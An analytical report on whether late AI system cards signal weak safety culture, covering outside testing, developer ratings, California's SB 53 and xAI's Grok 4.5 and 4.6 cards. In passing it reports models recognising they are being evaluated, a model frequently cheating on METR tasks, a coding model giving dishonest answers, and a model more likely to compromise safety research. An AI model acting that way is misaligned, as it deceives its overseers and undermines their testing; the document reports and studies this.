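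Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* shows what outside testers can do in a week. The British institute got an early version of the model on 22 September and described its work as "a preliminary exploration". In the institute's test scenarios, the model said unprompted that it was being evaluated 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research found no strategic deception in its tests, while comparison models had deceived in up to 12% of cases on some tasks. But Apollo couldn't rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic printed these doubts in full and acknowledged that both groups had sent their summaries "on fairly short notice".

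Settling such a doubt takes new experiments. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of a model's abilities, but usually can't design new methods or even repeat tests that failed. Opus 4.6 was a similar case. According to miclchen's list, Apollo received a first version 12 days before release and declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken a significant amount of time.

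Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6. But he wrote in the first part of his review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model had come only two months after Opus 4.5, was more than a minor upgrade, and had outgrown the company's hacking tests. In the second part he concluded that the process Anthropic used to judge its models' risks "is breaking down". If he is right, a fast pace weakens testing because developers need time between models to build harder tests, and measuring how late system cards are would not reveal this.

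More time wouldn't solve every problem with testing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. METR tried to measure how long a software task, in human working time, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's frequent cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement. Testers also depend on what developers tell them. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed without verification that several statements from OpenAI were true, including that training hadn't suppressed relevant abilities.

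A drawback of long tests is that the developer may keep changing the model while outsiders examine it. Google dealt with this by running its full set of tests for weapons risks on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited extra tests on the final one. The outside testers, whom Google did not name, also tested an earlier version. Doing so is a sensible way to have results ready by launch day if the two versions hardly differ. Google reported no material change in capability between them, but readers of the card can't check that.

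Outside evaluators can also finish their work after the card is published. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4 April 2025, but Anthropic released the model in February. A card published with the model could not have included METR's report.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the British institute test its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release, which caused concern in the British government. The card for that model also covers Claude Fable 5.1, the version open to the public, which counts as on time. Anyone counting late cards should therefore record the length of outside testing next to the lag, and enter "unknown" where the developer hasn't disclosed it.

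## Whether lateness agrees with other evidence about safety culture

If late system cards indicate a weak safety culture, developers with late cards should also do badly on other measures of how seriously they take safety. This comparison is informative only when those measures don't count documents, because a rating that gives points for publishing cards will tend to agree with a count of late cards whatever the companies' cultures are like.

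Two ratings cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and in both, Anthropic does best of the five and xAI worst. A count of on-time system cards also puts Anthropic first and xAI last. But with only five companies, chance could explain this agreement, and the order of the other three varies between measures.

### Three ratings of AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so each expert could decide which mattered most. It converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains.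 Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65.

The second rating measures openness, which is narrower than safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data sources, its energy use or its rules for acceptable use. The scores are based on each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. Of the five developers, Anthropic did best with 46 points, followed by Google, OpenAI and Meta. xAI scored 14, tying for last among all 13 companies.

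The third piece of evidence is Wang and colleagues' scoring of 16 companies on their White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and Meta. xAI has no score because it never signed the commitments.

The transparency index and the White House scoring are not fully independent of each other. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both, and the method for the White House scoring came from the index's first edition.

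### How far the ratings already count system cards

Seven of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators concern public reporting, including reports of safety evaluations and adversarial testing. A thorough system card could satisfy all seven. Three more concern adversarial testing itself, which companies tend to describe in their cards, so a company could earn up to a third of its points from its cards.

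The cards' publication dates did not affect the scores, however, because the team accepted whatever a company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o came out 87 days after the model but could earn the same points as a card published on release day. OpenAI's first place is therefore no evidence about lateness either way.

Two of the transparency index's 100 indicators score timing. One requires the developer to have tested the model's capabilities before release and published the results "concurrent with release", and the other requires the same for risks. Google failed the risk indicator for Gemini 2.5, as expected given that its card was 22 days late. This agreement shows that two sets of observers measured the same delay, but it reveals nothing new about Google's culture.

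The difference between the capability and risk indicators is more informative. Every company except the image company Midjourney published capability results in time (12 of 13), but only four published risk results in time (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI). Google, Meta and xAI evidently managed to write up benchmark scores by release day, which weakens the excuse that a card is late because writing takes time. However, risk results do need more checking, and a company could also fail the risk indicator by publishing too little instead of too late.

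Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives. Capability scores help sell a model, while published risks may help people who later sue the company. If they are right, the late cards reflect culture in the relevant sense, because they show what a company does when disclosure and commercial interest conflict.

The Future of Life Institute's index uses model cards as the evidence for its indicator on dangerous-capability tests. That indicator is part of the Risk Assessment domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. Another sixth comes from Information Sharing, which gives companies credit for disclosures such as their models' standing instructions and for answering the institute's survey. xAI did not answer the survey in 2026, for the first time since the index began.

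The institute publishes a letter grade for each domain, so the scores can be roughly recalculated without these two. Averaging the other four gives about 2.4 for Anthropic, 1.9 for OpenAI, 1.7 for Google DeepMind, 0.9 for Meta and 0.3 for xAI. The companies stay in the same order, so that order doesn't result from the credit for cards and other disclosures.

However, every expert received the full evidence file, whichever domains they graded. An expert who had read that xAI reported no tests of AI research ability might well have graded its governance more harshly too. A general impression of each company could lead experts to rank the companies in the same order in every domain, and published cards would have helped to form that impression.

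### Measures that leave system cards out

Some parts of the ratings have little to do with system cards. The table shows four of them beside the number of on-time cards, counted from the first day of public access. The grades and the whistleblowing score are from the Future of Life Institute, and the monitoring column is from the transparency index.

| Developer | On-time cards | Current harms | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy (0 to 10) | Monitoring after release (of 7) |
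|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 of 3 | B- | B | 5.7 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3 of 5 | C | C | 5.4 | 5 |
| Google | 2 of 4 | C | C- | 5.6 | 3 |
| Meta | unknown | D- | D+ | 4.7 | 2 |
| xAI | 0 of 1 | F | F | 1.0 | 0 |

The grade for current harms depends on how models perform on safety benchmarks and on problems that have occurred in use. The experts criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. They marked Meta down over children's safety and cited lawsuits against OpenAI and Google over suicides and self-harm. Publishing a system card on time could not by itself have prevented these problems.

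A whistleblowing policy relates more directly to safety culture, because it governs what happens to an employee who objects. The Future of Life Institute scored each policy on 29 items, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the company promises not to retaliate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all got full marks for protecting people who report a breach of the company's safety framework, and xAI got none.

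One item directly relevant to late cards is whether the policy protects employees who report deception of outside evaluators, suppression of safety results or inadequate disclosure of risks. Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10, OpenAI 2 and xAI 0. Google scored higher than OpenAI but has been late for a larger share of its releases, so these scores don't support the idea that companies with better protections publish sooner.

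The monitoring indicators include rewards for outsiders who find flaws, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and reports of misuse. OpenAI met five of the seven indicators, Anthropic met four, and xAI met none.

xAI is last in all four columns, and Meta is fourth. The first three places are much less settled. On whistleblowing, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are only 0.3 points apart, and a different reading of one or two clauses could reverse them.

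A good policy also doesn't prove that staff feel able to use it. The experts found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. Meta scored 4.7 for its policy while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaks it. Anthropic dropped such clauses from severance agreements in 2024, and the institute knew of no recent public case of retaliation there. That is reassuring, but it could mean either that the company treats critics well or that nobody has complained in public.

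The institute described better evidence, such as an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but it relied on lawsuits, leaks, resignations and leaders' statements. It acknowledged that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". So even a perfect match between late cards and this index would show only that late cards track what outside experts can observe, not culture itself.

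Another approach is to test the models directly instead of relying on documentation. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of this kind on 1 December. It combines four public evaluations with the firm's own test of whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests when users try common tricks, and it also checks that the model still answers harmless ones. These scores don't depend on when a system card is published, but they rate products instead of organisations, and a company could build good filters while ignoring its staff's warnings.

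### Why five developers prove little

A rank correlation expresses how closely two orders agree. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n companies without ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

If two rankings of five developers are identical except that OpenAI and Google have swapped adjacent places, each of those two is off by one rank, and the squared rank differences add up to 2. With n = 5 the divisor is 120, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/120, or 0.9.

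With only five companies, a correlation of 0.9 could easily happen by chance. Five companies can be ranked in 120 different orders. One of these matches a given list exactly, and four others differ from it only by a swap of two neighbours, so a random order would give a correlation of 0.9 or more in 5 cases out of 120, or about 4% of the time. A two-sided test also includes orders that are just as close to the reverse of the list, which doubles the figure to about 8%. Researchers usually want less than 5%. With five developers, only a perfect correlation meets that threshold in a two-sided test, at 2 in 120, or 1.7%.

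Only four developers can be compared, because Meta has no known outcomes in the count of on-time cards. Ranking the four by on-time share gives the same order as ranking them by the Future of Life Institute's overall scores, so the rank correlation is 1. But if the two rankings were unrelated, a perfect match or a perfect reversal would still occur by chance 2 times in 24, or 8% of the time, so no result from four developers could be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

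Learning Meta's share could strengthen the result or seriously weaken it. If Meta fell between Google and xAI, the correlation across all five developers would be 1. If it came last, or between OpenAI and Google, the correlation would be 0.9. If Meta had the best record, the correlation would drop to 0.4, which about a quarter of random orders would match or exceed. A two-sided test would double that probability.

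The agreement also depends on how one counts releases. If OpenAI's Pro versions count as releases, its share falls below Google's 2 of 4. Lateness would then match the transparency index and the whistleblowing scores perfectly, but would no longer match the Future of Life Institute's overall order. Someone could therefore choose a counting rule that makes lateness agree with a particular rating.

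xAI's position rests on Grok 4 alone, and a single card could change it. The file name of its card for Grok 4.1 carries the date 17 November 2025. If xAI released the model on that day or later, its on-time share would go from zero to one in two, level with Google's.

The ratings also change between editions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, xAI scored 1.17 and Meta 1.10. Seven months later the two had switched places, so the index's rankings of these five developers in the two editions have a correlation of only 0.9. The transparency index's rankings have changed more. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 among the six companies scored in every edition, and the bottom two by 2025. The team had replaced or changed most of the indicators in the meantime,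 so the companies' practices may have changed less than their ranks.

If the true correlation between lateness and another measure of safety culture were 0.6, a study would need about 20 developers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. But hardly 20 companies in the world regularly release advanced models, and many of those publish too little for anyone to calculate a lag.

### When the card exists but the company may have broken its rules

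Another way to test the indicator is to look at individual releases where a company seems to have broken its own safety rules. If lateness closely tracked safety culture, these releases would tend to have late cards.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is a clear exception. OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026 with its card on time. It was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

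OpenAI disputes this. It says the safeguards are necessary only when a High cybersecurity rating comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work unaided for extended periods. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the card to clarify what it meant.

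The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure about the model's autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, read the documents and thought the wording was unambiguous. Nolan reported that the office of California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

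OpenAI's reading may well be what the framework's drafters intended, since a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But a company that discovers an ambiguity in its own rules can correct them before a release, and OpenAI instead explained its reading in a document that came out with the model. The weakness of its position is that it interpreted the rule when the rule was inconvenient. This release would not count against OpenAI in a tally of late cards.

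xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is similar in form, but the facts are plainer. In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework that set a limit of 50% on how often a model may give dishonest answers in a test. Soon afterwards it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. AI Lab Watch noticed the discrepancy, and The Information reported that xAI's own documents showed a violation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused the company of "trying to do so quietly".

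xAI's argument has some merit, because a test of honesty in conversation may be a poor guide to how a programming tool behaves. But programmers depend on such tools to report truthfully whether the code works, so honesty still matters. xAI had also written the limit only weeks before, and could have exempted coding models in the framework if it had meant to.

This case fits both xAI's late card for Grok 4 and the experts' wider criticism of the company. The experts found that nothing in xAI's framework ties a breach of a limit to the decision whether to release a model, which makes the limits "effectively non-binding". For OpenAI, the two kinds of evidence conflict. Its cards have mostly been on time since mid-2025, but the experts objected that its leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, whose judgement OpenAI cited in defence of GPT-5.3-Codex.

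Both allegations relied on information the companies had published, so counting reported violations could make a developer that publishes on time look worse than a secretive one. The mismatch between lateness and alleged violations is therefore only weak evidence against lateness as an indicator.

The sources of the criticism also overlap. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, is one of the seven experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute. She may have judged OpenAI fairly, but her grades and Encode's complaint aren't independent of each other as evidence.

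Some retreats from safety promises do not affect when developers publish system cards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models came near agreed danger levels. One expert thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks at every company. Anthropic has the best record of publishing cards on time, and keeping its pledge would not have changed that record.

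### Prompt cards can still be poor

A card published on release day can still contain little, and the institute's evidence file shows how much the contents vary. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 has two pages of results covering biology, chemistry and hacking, and the hacking results come from two existing benchmarks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has about eight pages on biological and chemical risks and about seven on hacking, including tests on simulated networks and a search for unknown flaws in widely used software. Meta's report on Muse Spark has 19 pages on chemical and biological risks, more than Anthropic or OpenAI published for the models in the same comparison, although Meta ranks well below both overall.

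Length is a crude measure. xAI's two pages would be enough if the tests were the right ones, but the experts found "gaping holes" in them, including no data on AI research. The Grok 4.1 card also did not assign the model a risk level, so even if the card was published on time, readers could not learn from it how dangerous xAI believed the model to be.

Cards from the more punctual developers also have problems with their contents. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They reported that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results, because they depend on Anthropic's private test methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. They found that OpenAI and Google also report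 results that outsiders cannot reproduce. They judged Anthropic better than the other two at comparing its models with competitors' and at disclosing contamination, which is the presence of test questions in the training data, but noted that Anthropic had stopped providing some details about contamination.

The researchers' most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed Mythos 5's setbacks "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". According to the card, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting hidden instructions and at handling conversations about self-harm. The researchers found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and considered the pattern common to the industry.

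An honest card with a flattering summary is still far more useful than no card. The researchers could make their complaint because Anthropic had published the figures. But most readers of a 319-page document will rely on the summary, so a developer could publish on time and still avoid bad publicity by putting the bad news deep in the card. Simula's comparison covers only a handful of cards from three companies, too few to show whether punctual cards have more or less flattering summaries than late ones.

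The transparency index confirms that the weaknesses are widespread. Of its 13 companies, only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked. Google, Meta and xAI did not identify the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. On these points, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the highest on-time shares, did better than Google, Meta and xAI. Developers that publish on time may therefore also publish better content to some extent, but the index covered only one model per company, all from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

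### What lateness adds to the ratings

Lateness doesn't rank developers reliably. The order of OpenAI and Google depends on which counting rule is used, and the ratings also disagree about those two. xAI does worst on lateness and on every other measure in the table, but its lateness result is based on only one late card, Grok 4's.

The evidence is better for a simpler distinction, between developers that publish safety results at all and those that don't. All nine of the Future of Life Institute's companies can be compared this way. The institute's staff found biological and chemical test results for the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They found none for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, and no details for the Chinese company Z.ai. These last four companies scored between 0 and 0.5 on the quality of their whistleblowing policies, which has nothing to do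 with system cards, while the other five scored 1.0 or more. If four of the nine companies were picked at random, the chance of picking the four lowest scorers would be 1 in 126, or less than 1%.

Part of this result surely reflects openness in general. The institute gave zero when it found no information, and none of the four answered its questions on whistleblowing. Three of them are Chinese, and China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers. Mistral says it has a formal policy but has not published it. A company that tells outsiders little will do badly on both measures, even if its engineers are careful. Looking through many scores after the fact also makes it easy to find a striking pattern, so the probability deserves less trust than if somebody had predicted the result.

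Missing safety results thus look like a warning sign, while a delay of a few weeks means much less. Both can be noticed sooner than the ratings are published. The transparency index that came out in December 2025 judged models from May. The Future of Life Institute publishes its ratings twice a year, and its December 2025 edition still placed xAI fourth of eight companies, five months after Grok 4 had come out without a card. In the next edition, xAI was seventh of nine and had a failing grade. A customer or journalist could have seen in July 2025 that the card was missing and asked xAI for its test results. It is also worth asking for the results when a card is two weeks late, but the delay alone is no reason to think that the company's safety culture is worse than a punctual competitor's.

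## What changed when publication at release became law

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to publish a safety report by the day they deploy a model. Before then, a developer that published late broke a custom or, at most, the spirit of a voluntary promise. Now it may be breaking the law, which changes what outsiders can infer from a late system card and, even more, from a punctual one.

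### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill by the same senator. SB 53 omits requirements from the earlier bill, including annual outside audits and safety procedures before training, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

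Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A developer can put this information in a system card instead of writing a separate report.

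Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. The only exception is access primarily for developing or evaluating the model. Labels such as "experimental" don't exempt a release, nor does limiting it to paying subscribers. If the law had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish a report on the day of the experimental release.

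The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report, so it sets its own test for when it must publish. This makes it unclear whether Google had to publish a report when it released its upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, six weeks after the law took effect. Google argued at the time that the gain in capability didn't trigger its framework. If its criteria for a new report follow the same reasoning, it may not have had to publish one on release day. Otherwise, it may have met a legal duty seven days late.

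OpenAI has an easier defence for its Pro versions, which seem to use the same weights as the ordinary models, because the law's threshold counts only the computing used in training. Anthropic had proposed a rule that might have covered them, requiring companies to publish a card for each new model and whenever they gave an older model a "substantial and new capability". That rule depends on what customers can newly do with a model, which outsiders can test more easily than they can detect a change to its weights.

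The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, and only large developers are liable. A smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but doesn't risk this penalty.

### How short a lawful report can be

The seven items that every frontier developer must publish would fit on half a page. The four summaries required of large developers take more work, but their length depends on the company's own framework, because they cover only assessments "conducted pursuant to" it. If the framework calls for only two tests, the company can summarise just those. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing an earlier draft, called the approach "light-touch" and noted that the bill prescribed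 no particular standards. According to the committee's later analysis, amendments simplified the disclosure requirements further.

The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. Much of a long system card falls outside this definition. The summaries wouldn't have to include OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o sometimes imitated users' voices, or most results on bias, self-harm or Deep Research's handling of personal data.

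The note OpenAI published a day after releasing Deep Research was too thin to count as a system card, but it might come close to satisfying SB 53 if OpenAI added the seven basic items and a few sentences about outside evaluators. A developer may also redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it describes the kind of material it removed, explains why, and keeps the full text for five years.

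SB 53 also penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew suggested that xAI in particular should heed this rule, given its record with Grok Code Fast 1. But the rule also gives companies a reason to promise little, and those that promise fewer assessments have fewer to report. Even in a short report, though, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless it does so in good faith and has reasonable grounds.

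### New York and the European Union

New York has adopted nearly the same deadline as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A frontier developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new or substantially modified model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. This wording matches California's. Companies that only build products on other developers' models are exempt, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

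New York also lets developers set their own criteria for a substantial modification, judging by the framework requirements listed in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act and could use that power to define the phrase. Since the largest developers already face the same deadline in California, researchers are unlikely to get a new comparison of behaviour before and after a law when New York's act takes effect in January 2027.

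Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model by the time they place it on the EU market. The Code covers more dangers than SB 53 does. According to METR, its required subjects include harmful manipulation as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control. Companies have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore meet the European deadline without publishing anything at launch, so a count of public cards can't show whether companies are meeting it.

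### Grok 4.5: six days late

xAI is the most interesting developer to watch under the new law because it had the worst record before it, having released Grok 4 without a card, as Nolan reported. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the company now trades as SpaceXAI.

xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* reported that the model was available that day on every plan of the programming tool Cursor and in xAI's own coding tool and developer console, though not in the EU. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, dates the public launch to 9 July but agrees that Cursor users had the model a day earlier. Park complained that xAI had released it with "no formal model card, no system card, and no safety benchmarks".

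SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) does exist, but it is dated 14 July, six days after release, so Park was probably right at the time of the launch. We don't know when xAI put the file online, so the true lag could be longer. xAI might reply that the full launch was still to come, because it wrote in the card that it would add Grok 4.5 to its consumer apps later. SB 53 leaves little room for that argument, since a programmer using the model through Cursor is a third party using it.

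A late card doesn't prove that xAI broke the law. The company could have published a separate short report on 8 July that reporters overlooked. The card also doesn't state how much computing went into training, so outsiders can't use it to confirm that the model is above the threshold. Still, it would be surprising if what xAI calls its "most intelligent model yet" were below it. The revenue test is unlikely to exempt xAI, because it includes affiliates' revenue and SpaceX now owns the company.

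The card's contents would also raise questions about compliance if xAI relied on it as its transparency report. The table compares this card and the next model's card with the law's requirements.

| Required by SB 53 | Grok 4.5 card | Grok 4.6 card |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Only the card's own date | Only the card's own date, which is also the release date |
| Supported languages | No list | No list |
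| Intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessments under the company's framework | Test results, but no framework named | Test results, with the framework named |
| Part played by outside evaluators | Outside groups ran some capability benchmarks; none described for catastrophic risk | Unnamed evaluators tested hacking; Scale AI tested refusals on nuclear and radiological weapons |

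xAI states in the Grok 4.5 card that its primary purpose is to describe the model's capabilities, "to inform where this model is most useful". The first results are for programming and office work. Safety results follow, and there are more of them than the two pages on dangerous capabilities in the Grok 4.1 card. The model answered 65.5% of questions on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and it complied with 0.73% of harmful requests when testers tried to get round its refusals. xAI concludes that the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry is "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came.

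The card also has results on AI research, which the experts grading xAI for the Future of Life Institute had found missing from the company's earlier documents. But xAI presents the model's ability to help train new versions of Grok as a selling point and doesn't discuss the risk.

Six days later xAI revised the document. The version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) marked 20 July has no change log, so readers have to compare the two files to find what changed. In the first version, Grok 4.5 easily led a table of hacking scores with 80.4%, partly because xAI listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 0% after it refused the tasks. In the revision, xAI used scores measured without safeguards, taken from competitors' own system cards, where it could. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1%, and two newly added models scored higher than Grok 4.5.

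Another change affects how readers should interpret the weapons results. xAI first said it measured its scores on a test of hazardous knowledge (90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry) with the released model's safeguards on. The revision gives identical scores but says the tests in that chapter were run without safeguards unless otherwise stated, so at least one description must be wrong. The revision also seems to have introduced an error. Grok 4.5's score for answering research questions changed from 85.3% to 38.4%, the same as its score on an unrelated database test in the document, and the 85.3% returned in the next model's card.

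Mistakes like these are to be expected when a company finishes its paperwork in a hurry after a launch. They don't show that anyone handled the tests carelessly, but a reader who relied on the first version would have misunderstood how Grok compared with its rivals at hacking.

### Grok 4.6: a date nobody can confirm

xAI announced Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, five weeks after Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) has three short paragraphs on safety. The company claims its "widest-ever suite of pre-deployment testing" but gives no safety results and no link to a card.

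Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026), which was online by 13 August, reported that xAI had released a second model in a row without a card. However, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, with a revision on 17 August. Forkast may have missed it, since it also didn't mention the Grok 4.5 card, which was a month old by then. But the date on the Grok 4.6 card doesn't prove that the company published it that day, because an unlinked document is easy to post late.

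The change log of 17 August implies that an earlier version existed, but not that it was public. If the dates in the file are right, the lag was probably between zero and five days. Free Systems lists the card under August, which is too imprecise to help. Its collection has no entry for Grok 4.5, so absence from a collection is poor evidence that a developer never published a card. The correct entry for Grok 4.6 is "unknown", though an archived copy of xAI's site from 12 or 13 August could settle it.

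The Grok 4.6 card is a better safety document than its predecessor. xAI names the framework behind its weapons tests and reports that the model scored below the framework's thresholds for knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry. xAI also gave an unrestricted version to outside evaluators, whom it didn't name, and says they confirmed its findings on hacking. It reports that Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 on some measures. Compliance with harmful requests on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, and dishonest answers under pressure rose from 0.67% to 1.90%.

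This time xAI listed its revisions. Within five days of the card's date, it had corrected the results of several tests, including those on hacking, self-harm and honesty. It didn't print the old figures, so readers can't tell how large the errors were. The new card also drops a test of whether the model favours one side of contentious issues, on which Grok 4.5 had shown bias in 20.4% of cases. SB 53 doesn't require such a test.

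It is unclear whether California has taken any action over Grok 4.5, or over any late transparency report. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) suggested in February that the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation could become the first test of the law, but that dispute concerns safeguards. From 2027, state agencies must publish yearly summaries of safety incidents and of reports from employees. The law does not require them to list late or missing transparency reports, so outsiders will still have to count those themselves.

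The maximum penalty for a violation is small for a company of this size. Park reports that Google pays SpaceXAI $920 million a month to rent computing power, or about $1.3 million an hour, which is more than the maximum penalty. A public finding that the company broke a safety law might worry its customers and shareholders more than the fine would.

### Before and after January 2026

If SB 53 made developers more punctual, a larger share of their cards should have been on time in 2026 than in 2025. Among releases with a known outcome, measured from first public access, 4 of 8 cards (50%) were on time in 2025 and 4 of 6 (67%) were on time in 2026, counting Grok 4.5 as late and leaving out Grok 4.6. This improvement is very uncertain. If 6 of these 14 releases were picked at random, at least 4 of the 6 would have on-time cards in 47% of draws.

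The length of the delays changed more. In 2025 every late card took at least 22 days, and GPT-4.1 never got a card. The two late cards in 2026 took seven and six days. With six late or missing cards in total, the two shortest delays would both fall in 2026 by chance one time in 15.

But the improvement started before the law took effect. Splitting the cards at 1 August 2025 instead shows a jump from 0 of 4 on time to 8 of 10, a much more striking change than the one in January.

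The law may still have contributed to the improvement in the autumn. Legislators proposed it in January 2025 and Newsom signed it in September, so companies had time to change their practices before the deadline. But the criticism of Google, the British lawmakers' letter and the new European rules all came in the same year, and the dates of a few cards are not enough to separate the law's effect from theirs.

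A better study would compare models above the computing threshold with models below it. Critics complain about late or missing cards for both, but SB 53 covers only the larger models. If only the larger models' cards had become more punctual after January 2026, the law would be the most likely reason. Outsiders can't make this comparison reliably because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. The smaller models would also tend to be less important, and companies were already less likely to write cards for those.

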